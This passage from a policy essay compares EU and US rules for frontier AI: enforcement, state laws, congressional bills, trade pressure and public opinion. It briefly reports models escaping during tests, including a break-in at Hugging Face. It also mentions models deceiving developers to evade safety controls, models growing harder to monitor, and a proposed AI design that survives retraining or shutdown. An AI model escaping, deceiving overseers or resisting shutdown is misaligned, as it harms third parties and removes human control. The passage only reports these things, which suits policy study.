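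The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* gives that figure for the companies that received questions about copyright, and the safety inquiry was smaller.

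Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that only some developers of the most advanced models received the safety questions. The Commission asked these developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. In October she named OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies as recipients of requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

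It is less clear when the Commission first asked about the escapes. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an investigation into them in mid-October. But Virkkunen's statement in that article, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), mentions only "security, external evaluation and monitoring", the same subjects as in August, so she may have been describing the earlier requests.

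According to Uuk, a Commission spokesperson said the questions reported in November covered how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has confirmed only that it sent requests and is assessing the replies.

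American authorities have pursued the same companies under older laws. Bot Mutiny, citing Axios, reports that on 14 October the Federal Trade Commission ordered both companies to hand over documents about safety incidents. A non-profit has also sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI says the suit has no merit. So far the United States and the EU have reached a similar stage, although the United States has no federal law written for these models.

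### California, New York and Illinois

The strictest duties in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The table compares these duties with those in the EU.

| | EU, AI Act and code of practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Sent to the AI Office; a public summary only where needed to manage risks | Developer must publish it and follow it | Developer must publish it and follow it |
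| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit of the developer | No | No | No |
| Power to order a model off the market | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
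| Start | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. In July, "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI", by the law firm Morrison Foerster, described it as the first state law to require such an audit. The EU's code asks developers to let outside experts test their riskiest models, with some exceptions. These tests examine what a model can do, while an audit can also check whether the company kept its promises. But a company with a weak safety plan could pass an audit that only checks whether it followed that plan.

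State law also requires more public disclosure than EU law. In California, the public can read a developer's whole safety plan, except for passages the company may remove to protect trade secrets or security. In the EU, the public may see only a summary. California also makes large developers send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The state can require this because many leading developers have their headquarters there.

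The EU has much stronger powers over a dangerous model than California does. It can order the model off the market, which California's attorney general can't do under SB 53, although he can sue a developer for breaking its own safety plan. For a company with sales of €20 billion, the EU's maximum fine is also several hundred times California's maximum penalty for one violation.

SB 53 also defines a reportable incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls counts only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach, one of the most serious loss-of-control incidents so far, may not have qualified as a reportable incident, in which case California's 15-day reporting deadline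 would not have applied.

### The bills before Congress

Three proposals in Congress would go further than state laws. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the mildest proposal, because it contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The EU requires no such approval, so American law would be stricter than European law on this point if the bill passed.

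The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could examine a model months before it went on sale. Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions against third parties, which might cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, while the leading models change every few months.

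All three would give new powers to the executive branch. A president who could block models could threaten to do so if a company refused to help with surveillance. The administration is said to have made a similar threat against Anthropic even without such a law. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring published reasons and quick court review.

### Europe's distance from the frontier

The EU has far less AI technology than the United States. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) estimated that European models were 6 to 12 months behind the best ones and that Europe hosted 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, although the EU alone produces roughly a sixth of the world's economic output. The report's evidence ends in November 2025, so the lag may have changed since.

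A lag of 6 to 12 months sounds short. But in 2025 the research group METR found that the length of the software tasks that AI could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, had doubled about every seven months. At that pace:

relative task length = 2^(−lag in months / 7)

This gives about 0.55 for a lag of 6 months and 0.30 for 12 months. If the best American model could do tasks that take an expert 10 hours, the best European one could do tasks that take 3 to 5.5 hours. That may be good enough for office work, but a hospital or power company under attack from a better model would be in a worse position.

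Negele and colleagues conclude that Europe may have to choose between depending heavily on foreign AI and becoming economically and strategically marginal. They also find that Europe's main sources of leverage give it limited influence. The best known of these is ASML, the Dutch company that makes the only machines capable of printing the most advanced chips. Those machines contain American parts, which gives the US government some control over where ASML can sell them.

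### Models that no one sells in Europe

The EU's enforcement powers come from its market, so they may not reach a company's most capable model if the company keeps it for its own research or supplies it only to the US government. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its preamble says the duties should not apply to a model used only for internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

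The test escapes have led to a practical dispute over when the Act applies. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at the firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. A Commission official answered that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has EU customers.

The Commission's reading is sensible as policy, since a break-in does the same damage whether or not the model was for sale. But the reading is harder to support from the text, because an accidental escape is not an obvious way of putting a product on the market. Even if the reading is upheld, the Commission would gain power over an internal model only after something had gone wrong in Europe, and would have none over a model that stayed secret and worked as its owner intended.

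The Commission still has some leverage over a developer that sells in the EU. For example, a developer with sales of $40 billion a year, including $8 billion from the EU, would probably answer questions about an internal model to protect those EU sales. But the Act allows fines and restrictions only for breaking its rules, so the Commission could not lawfully block the developer's other products merely because the developer refused to show a model that the Act does not cover. If the Commission could block them, the developer would compare the $8 billion with the value of secrecy, and a large military contract might be worth more.

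Withdrawing a model would also hurt the Europeans who use it. A third of workers in the European countries that Bick and colleagues surveyed already use generative AI in their jobs. As more of their employers depend on a particular American model, the threat to withdraw it becomes less believable. A company with no European business has even less to fear, as Clearview's unpaid fines suggest.

Market access therefore gives the EU considerable power over the models that Europeans use, some influence over what the same companies do internally, and almost no influence over models built for a foreign government. Models built for a foreign government could be the most dangerous to popular control, and the Act would exempt such models even in Europe if governments used them only for military or national security purposes.

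### Building, bargaining or regulating

Countries without a leading developer could build frontier models together. The usual precedents are Airbus, the European aircraft maker, and CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. European governments could tax some of the profits from a European model, and no foreign government could switch it off. But building one would be very expensive. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for a few very large AI computing centres, while Microsoft alone planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in one financial year.

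Forethought advises Europe against trying to catch up with the United States, because it looks too hard. This is a good argument against racing to build the best model, but a weaker one against building a reserve model. A model a year behind the best could keep hospitals and tax offices running if an American supplier cut them off. Europe would still need to control whoever ran a joint project to build one, since a single public laboratory would also concentrate power.

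Forethought instead proposes that Britain, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan bargain with the United States, using the fact that Washington needs them in its competition with China. They could invest in American developers and host their data centres in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. Forethought expects American companies to develop superintelligence, AI far beyond human abilities, and imagines the United States producing as much as 99 per cent of the world's output.

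Access to the most capable models could be worth a great deal. AI needs factories, skilled workers and trusted brands to create value, and most of these are outside the United States. If several developers compete on price, much of the gain could go to their customers.

The bargain relies on these countries threatening to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China if Washington refuses. That threat is hard to believe from Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips but depends on American help to deter a Chinese invasion. Without Taiwan, the other countries would have much less leverage.

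Forethought adds a backup plan, in which these countries persuade the United States to design its superintelligence so that it refuses to crush them. Forethought acknowledges that a binding design would have to survive any later attempt to retrain, replace or switch off the AI, which would give a machine permanent power. It also expects that other countries would struggle to verify the design.

Even a successful bargain would mainly reduce inequality between countries. A German company could buy the same model as an American one, but German voters would still have no influence over the people who control it. Forethought thinks stronger middle powers would help with this indirectly, because the world would not depend on one country's political system. It also lists disadvantages, including a greater risk of war and more pressure to develop dangerous technology quickly.

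The EU has so far relied mostly on regulating access, which is much cheaper than building and needs no agreement with Washington. This approach also fits well with part of Forethought's plan. If American developers ran more of their models in European data centres, European authorities could enter the buildings and courts could order the machines shut down. A company could copy a model to another country before the shutdown, but it could not move the chips as easily.

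### Whether regulation protects the largest developers

Critics of frontier regulation argue that it can protect the companies it is meant to restrain. If complying costs $5 million a year, that is 10 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $50 million, but 0.01 per cent for one with sales of $50 billion. Large companies can also afford to help write the rules. The result would be fewer competitors, and so fewer companies for a government to pressure.

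The usual reply is that small companies are exempt. In California and New York, a developer with revenue of $50 million does not have the duties of a large one. The EU's threshold depends instead on the computing used to train a model, and is set at 10^25 operations. An advanced chip of the generation that was standard in 2024 does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so reaching the EU's threshold would take about 7 million chip-hours, which costs about $14 million at $2 an hour. California's threshold of 10^26 operations corresponds to about $140 million.

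The critics have a point that $5 million for compliance would be a serious extra cost for a developer just above the EU's threshold. It matters much less at the frontier, where developers spend billions on chips and data centres. The cost of computing keeps most newcomers out, and they would face it without any AI law.

Whether a law entrenches the leading companies depends partly on what it requires. Publishing a safety plan costs little and delays nobody. Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, is more likely to entrench the leaders, because an established company can keep selling its previous model while it waits, but a newcomer has nothing to sell. Congress could set a deadline for the regulator's decision, but an understaffed regulator would then have to approve models it had not properly tested.

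## How each side's rules affect the other

American companies sell the same AI models in the United States and the EU, European pension funds own shares in those companies, and each government tries to change the other's laws. European rules may therefore be protecting some Americans, and American threats may be weakening some European rules.

### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford's theory of the Brussels effect holds that companies apply EU rules worldwide under five conditions. The EU needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, and stricter rules than other places. The rules must cover something that can't easily move abroad, which she calls an inelastic target. The company's conduct must also be indivisible, meaning that following the European rule only in Europe would be impractical or too expensive.

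AI easily meets the condition on market size, because the EU has about 450 million people and few developers of consumer products would give up that market. The EU's capacity to enforce its rules is more doubtful. The Commission can order a model off the market, but the AI Office has only a few dozen people to supervise the developers.

Which side has the stricter rules depends on the subject. The EU's AI Act sets demanding requirements for hiring software, but companies have little reason to adopt them worldwide before they apply in Europe. California requires developers of the most capable models to publish more than the EU does, and Illinois will require more auditing, so a company that follows the strictest rule everywhere would sometimes be following an American one.

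When the AI Act's rules depend on where people use a system, companies cannot avoid them by moving. A program that scores job applicants in Milan, for example, falls under the Act even if its maker is in Texas. Companies can move research and testing, but the Act mostly exempts these activities.

Indivisibility is the hardest condition for AI to meet. A company that wants to sell in Europe has a financial reason to apply a European rule everywhere if

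cost of a separate European version > cost of following the rule outside Europe

Suppose following a European privacy rule outside Europe would cost a company €100 million a year in lost advertising. If the company can switch off the offending feature for Europeans at a cost of €5 million, it will follow the rule only in Europe. If the rule instead affects how the company trains its model, and a second training run would cost €300 million, training one model to the European standard is cheaper. The company can also stay out of Europe or enter late.

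### Products that companies delayed or changed for Europe

Companies have often been able to offer an AI product in one market while delaying or withholding it in another. Google opened its chatbot Bard to Americans in March 2023 but to people in the EU only in July, after the Irish data protection authority raised concerns. In 2024 Meta refused to license the image-processing versions of its Llama models to people and companies based in the EU.

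Apple released its AI features on American iPhones in October 2024 and on European ones in April 2025, blaming the DMA for the delay. Europeans could meanwhile use the features in English on Macs, which the DMA did not cover. This makes a purely technical explanation unlikely, but it doesn't prove that the law required the delay, because a company can also hold back a feature to turn its customers against a regulator.

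Google makes a similar complaint about search. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, says the DMA forces the company to remove live prices and availability for hotels, flights and restaurants (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). Whether this hurts Europeans depends on whether they find better offers on competing sites.

Even some of the usual examples of the Brussels effect are weaker than they look. Mei and Broyde mention that Meta began storing European users' data locally to comply with the GDPR, and that Google offered a choice of browsers. Those changes were for Europeans and would do little for Americans.

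### Safety documents that everyone can read

The models behind these products are harder to divide between the two markets. Developers normally train and test a model before selling it anywhere, so a test for dangerous abilities that they run to satisfy the AI Office also covers the model Americans use. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish their safety plans and many of their test results online, so Americans and Europeans can read the same documents.

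European law was probably not the main reason AI developers began publishing safety plans. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google in May 2024. That month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such plans. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models started more than a year later. Developers may have acted partly in anticipation, since the EU was already negotiating the Act in 2023, but they also had other reasons, including pressure from staff and other governments. California now requires the largest developers to publish their plans, so its law would be a more direct obstacle than the AI Act if one of them wanted to stop.

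The Brussels effect also occurs when other governments copy EU law. South Korea's general AI law, in force since January 2026, puts special duties on high-impact uses, as EU law does. Colorado copied the European approach too, but repealed its law before it took effect.

The Trump administration is trying to discourage such copying. In December 2025 the office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) warned that it would treat other countries that pursue "an EU-style strategy" the way it treats the EU, according to CEPA's *USTR Bares Its Claws on Euro Tech Rules*. In April 2026 the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, told Congress he hoped for "outcomes" on digital rules from South Korea and Australia as well as the EU, The Korea Times (2026) reported. A smaller country that sells a lot to the United States might decide not to risk that trade by passing a European-style AI law.

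### Tariff threats and visa bans

American pressure on the EU works mainly through trade. In their 2025 Turnberry trade deal, the two sides promised "to address unjustified digital trade barriers", according to GMF's *The EU's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act*. They disagree about which barriers are unjustified. By December 2025 American officials had made clear that they would not lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium unless the EU eased some of its digital rules. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, answered that the EU had adopted its rules democratically and would protect them (Bloomberg's *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc's Tech Rules* (2025)).

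The United States also threatened individual companies. According to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*, the US Trade Representative named SAP, DHL and Mistral AI among the European firms that had free access to the American market, and said US law allowed fees or restrictions on foreign services. Mistral is the EU's best-known developer of AI models, so restrictions on it could also weaken Europe's effort to rely less on American models.

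The threats grew in the summer of 2026. A day after the EU ratified the trade deal, President Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on any country with a digital services tax on American companies (Stan, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*). In July, American lawmakers asked him to investigate the DMA and DSA under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Section 301 allows tariffs against countries whose trade practices the US government finds unreasonable or discriminatory.

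When the Commission announced its €890 million in fines for Google on 23 July, Greer said that "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire" (USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026)). The next day Trump announced an investigation and predicted that the fines would be "entirely reversed".

Four months later, neither the reversal nor a tariff over the fines had come. Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026), which summarises a Politico article, listed "digital discrimination" among the investigations still to come in late November. The United States proposed a 15 per cent tariff on EU goods that week, with comments due by 5 January (Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026)). But USTR (2026) based the tariff on excess manufacturing capacity, and the proposal covers 13 other economies too. Fifteen per cent is also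 the ceiling that the Turnberry deal set for most European goods. The proposal looks more like an attempt to rebuild the tariffs the Supreme Court struck down than a punishment for digital rules.

The US government has also targeted individuals. In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. They included Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had written to Musk, and the heads of organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation. One of them, Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, already lived in the United States, and a judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him.

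A visa ban has little effect on Breton because he had already left office. It is a greater threat to campaigners and researchers who need to work with American colleagues. The DSA depends partly on such people to find evidence against platforms, so a few bans could reduce enforcement if others became afraid to take part. There is no good measure of whether this has happened.

### What the pressure changed

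The United States has got the EU to talk about its digital rules. In April Greer said that the two sides were discussing the DMA "really for the first time ever", according to ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026). Šefčovič has also discussed a new forum on digital legislation, but the Commission has refused to reopen its main technology laws (Corlin, in *We are ready to discuss digital rules with the US*).

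Enforcement has mostly continued. In September 2025 the Commission delayed a €2.95 billion antitrust fine on Google for several days after Šefčovič raised concerns about the trade talks, then imposed it. It fined X that December and Google again in July. When the US Justice Department backed X's appeal against its fine, a Commission spokesman said that "nothing will change because of a DSA case", according to ABC News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026). But outsiders can't tell how many fines officials reduced or decided not to propose.

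Dropping a tax on digital companies may be the clearest concession so far. The Commission considered a digital levy for the EU's next long-term budget but left it out of its proposal in July 2025, during the trade talks. António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, revived the levy in his budget plan in November 2026. Raw Story reports that it would apply to companies with worldwide turnover above €750 million. Diplomats told Politico that many governments were less wary of a clash after the Republicans' defeat in the midterms.

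The levy could still fail without American pressure, because all 27 governments must agree to a new source of EU revenue. Ireland and Malta oppose it, and Sweden objects to new EU-wide taxes in principle. If it passed, it would collect little from AI unless it covered payments for access to models, which the existing national taxes do not.

American pressure can also backfire. *Facing barbs and pressure from Trump, Europe's leaders close ranks* (Zampano and McNeil, 2026) describes how Trump's attacks on Italy's prime minister led other European leaders to support her, and cites analysts who think this unity makes it harder for him to negotiate with countries one at a time. The EU also has some leverage. According to Steptoe's *The EU's Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations*, it can suspend the trade deal if the United States doesn't implement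 its side by the end of 2026.

### Europe's own reasons for deregulating

We can help separate the effect of American pressure from the EU's own motives by comparing what Washington demanded with what the EU changed. Washington complained most about the DMA, the DSA and digital taxes. The EU kept enforcing the DMA and DSA but loosened the AI Act, and it is considering loosening GDPR rules too. If American threats were the main cause of these changes, we would expect the EU to have retreated most where the threats were strongest.

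The change of direction also began before Trump returned to office. Draghi's report on competitiveness, published in September 2024, called for simpler regulation and €750 billion to €800 billion of extra investment a year. It found that only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies were European. *The EU's AI Power Play* (Csernatoni, 2025) repeats the report's comparison of venture capital for AI in 2023, when the EU attracted $8 billion, China $15 billion and the United States $68 billion. A year after his report, Draghi called for a pause in the AI Act's high-risk rules.

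In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act. The Commission initially ruled out a pause, but proposed one in November after the standards bodies had missed another deadline. American companies were lobbying for much the same thing. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory calculated that the digital industry spent €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions, and that American firms had the largest budgets.

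Csernatoni cites European experts who think American interests created the story that regulation stifles European innovation, but Draghi and the companies behind the July letter are European and make the same complaint. She argues more convincingly that loosening the AI Act would not change Europe's cloud market, where Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold nearly 70 per cent and the largest European provider has 2 per cent. However, she accepts that a reputation for strict rules discourages founders and investors, so removing some rules might help even if they were never the main obstacle.

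Timing can make it easy to credit the wrong cause for a retreat from regulation. On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The same day, the European Commission adopted a work programme that dropped its proposed directive on liability for AI. The Commission cannot have written the programme in response to the speech, and it said it dropped the directive because the EU's lawmakers were unlikely to agree on it. Earlier American lobbying may have contributed to that disagreement, but European industry also contributed.

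Together, missing standards, poor growth and European business lobbying are enough to explain the postponement of the AI Act. American pressure probably made deregulation more urgent and may have affected particular decisions, especially on tax.

### What the public wants

Voters do not seem to want the gap between American and European regulation. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked several thousand Americans and more than 28,000 adults elsewhere, across 25 countries in all, how much they trusted the EU, the United States and China to regulate the use of AI effectively. The median share who trusted each was 53 per cent for the EU, 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China.

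Nine of the 25 countries Pew surveyed belong to the EU, so many respondents were judging their own institutions. The question also measures trust in a government, which may depend more on opinions of Trump or Xi Jinping than on any AI law. Most people could not describe the AI Act, and few of its duties applied at the time of the survey.

Pew's questions about people's own countries are more useful here. Among Americans, 44 per cent trusted their country to regulate AI effectively and 47 per cent distrusted it. In Greece, where the EU's AI Act applies, only 22 per cent trusted their country to do so. Half of Americans and half of Italians were more concerned than excited about AI, the highest share in any country surveyed.

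In October 2026, the polling centre AP-NORC reported that most American adults think AI is developing too fast ("Most adults think AI is developing too fast"). That answer doesn't show what they want done about it, since someone can hold this view and still distrust a new federal regulator.

In a 2025 Gallup survey of about 3,100 American adults, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. In the EU's 2024 Eurobarometer survey of 26,415 people, 84 per cent agreed that AI at work needs careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. The European wording mentions no drawback, so it is easier to agree with, and the two percentages can't show which public wants more regulation. But they do make it hard to attribute weaker American law to a lack of public support. The veto, the Constitution and company lobbying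 are more likely reasons.

### Whether the rules will converge

US and EU rules could converge if the United States adds rules or the EU drops them. Both changes have begun, with state laws on frontier models in the United States and the delay to the AI Act in the EU. The bills before Congress, which Democrats will control from January, would bring the two sides even closer.

The EU has also renewed its push for global AI rules since the midterms, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees working with Congress as an opportunity but expects it to take time. Commissioner Virkkunen is raising the matter in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, arguing that incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in cross borders and will probably happen again. Several groups have asked EU leaders to support Canada's proposal for an international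 AI board.

Congress can't negotiate an AI treaty in the president's place. The White House can also keep the subject off the G7's agenda in 2027, when the United States will chair the group. A narrow agreement to share information about AI incidents seems more realistic than common rules, because it would not require the United States to accept the EU's AI Act.

The case for continued divergence depends on laws and institutions that change slowly. The First Amendment would probably block an American version of the DSA whichever party is in power, and amending the Constitution requires ratification by three quarters of the states. Congress could create an enforcement agency, but the Commission already has one with power over all 27 EU countries. Welfare states are older than AI, and the current bills would not make American taxes and benefits resemble Denmark's.

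These arguments are mostly about different laws, so both can be right. Rules for frontier models are the most likely to converge, because the same few companies have to follow them and the same accidents alarm both governments. Speech law and redistribution are the least likely to converge. Rules for hiring, credit and benefits are harder to predict, because the EU could enforce its requirements for high-risk AI systems or postpone them again.

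Any second postponement should become public well before December 2027. The first took about eight months from the Commission's proposal to its entry into force. If another took as long, the Commission would have to propose it by early April 2027, although the EU could act faster in an emergency.

| Date | Decision | Would suggest convergence | Would suggest divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Congress acts on the frontier AI bills | A federal regulator with power to block models | No law, or a veto that Congress can't override |
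| 2027 | EU decides on the GDPR changes | Looser rules on AI training and data sales | Parliament blocks or narrows the changes |
| By the end of 2027 | EU governments agree on the next long-term budget | They drop the digital levy | They adopt it despite the threat of tariffs |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for listed uses | Another postponement, or similar duties in large American states | The duties apply and authorities enforce them |
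| During 2028 | Illinois's first yearly audits | The EU or Congress adopts a similar requirement | Illinois remains an exception |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for AI in products | Another postponement or broad exemptions | The duties apply on schedule |

The American presidential election on 7 November 2028 may matter more than any of these, but a new president would not take office until January 2029. By then, Europe's duties for high-risk hiring and credit systems should have applied for about a year, long enough to see whether companies changed their software only for Europeans.
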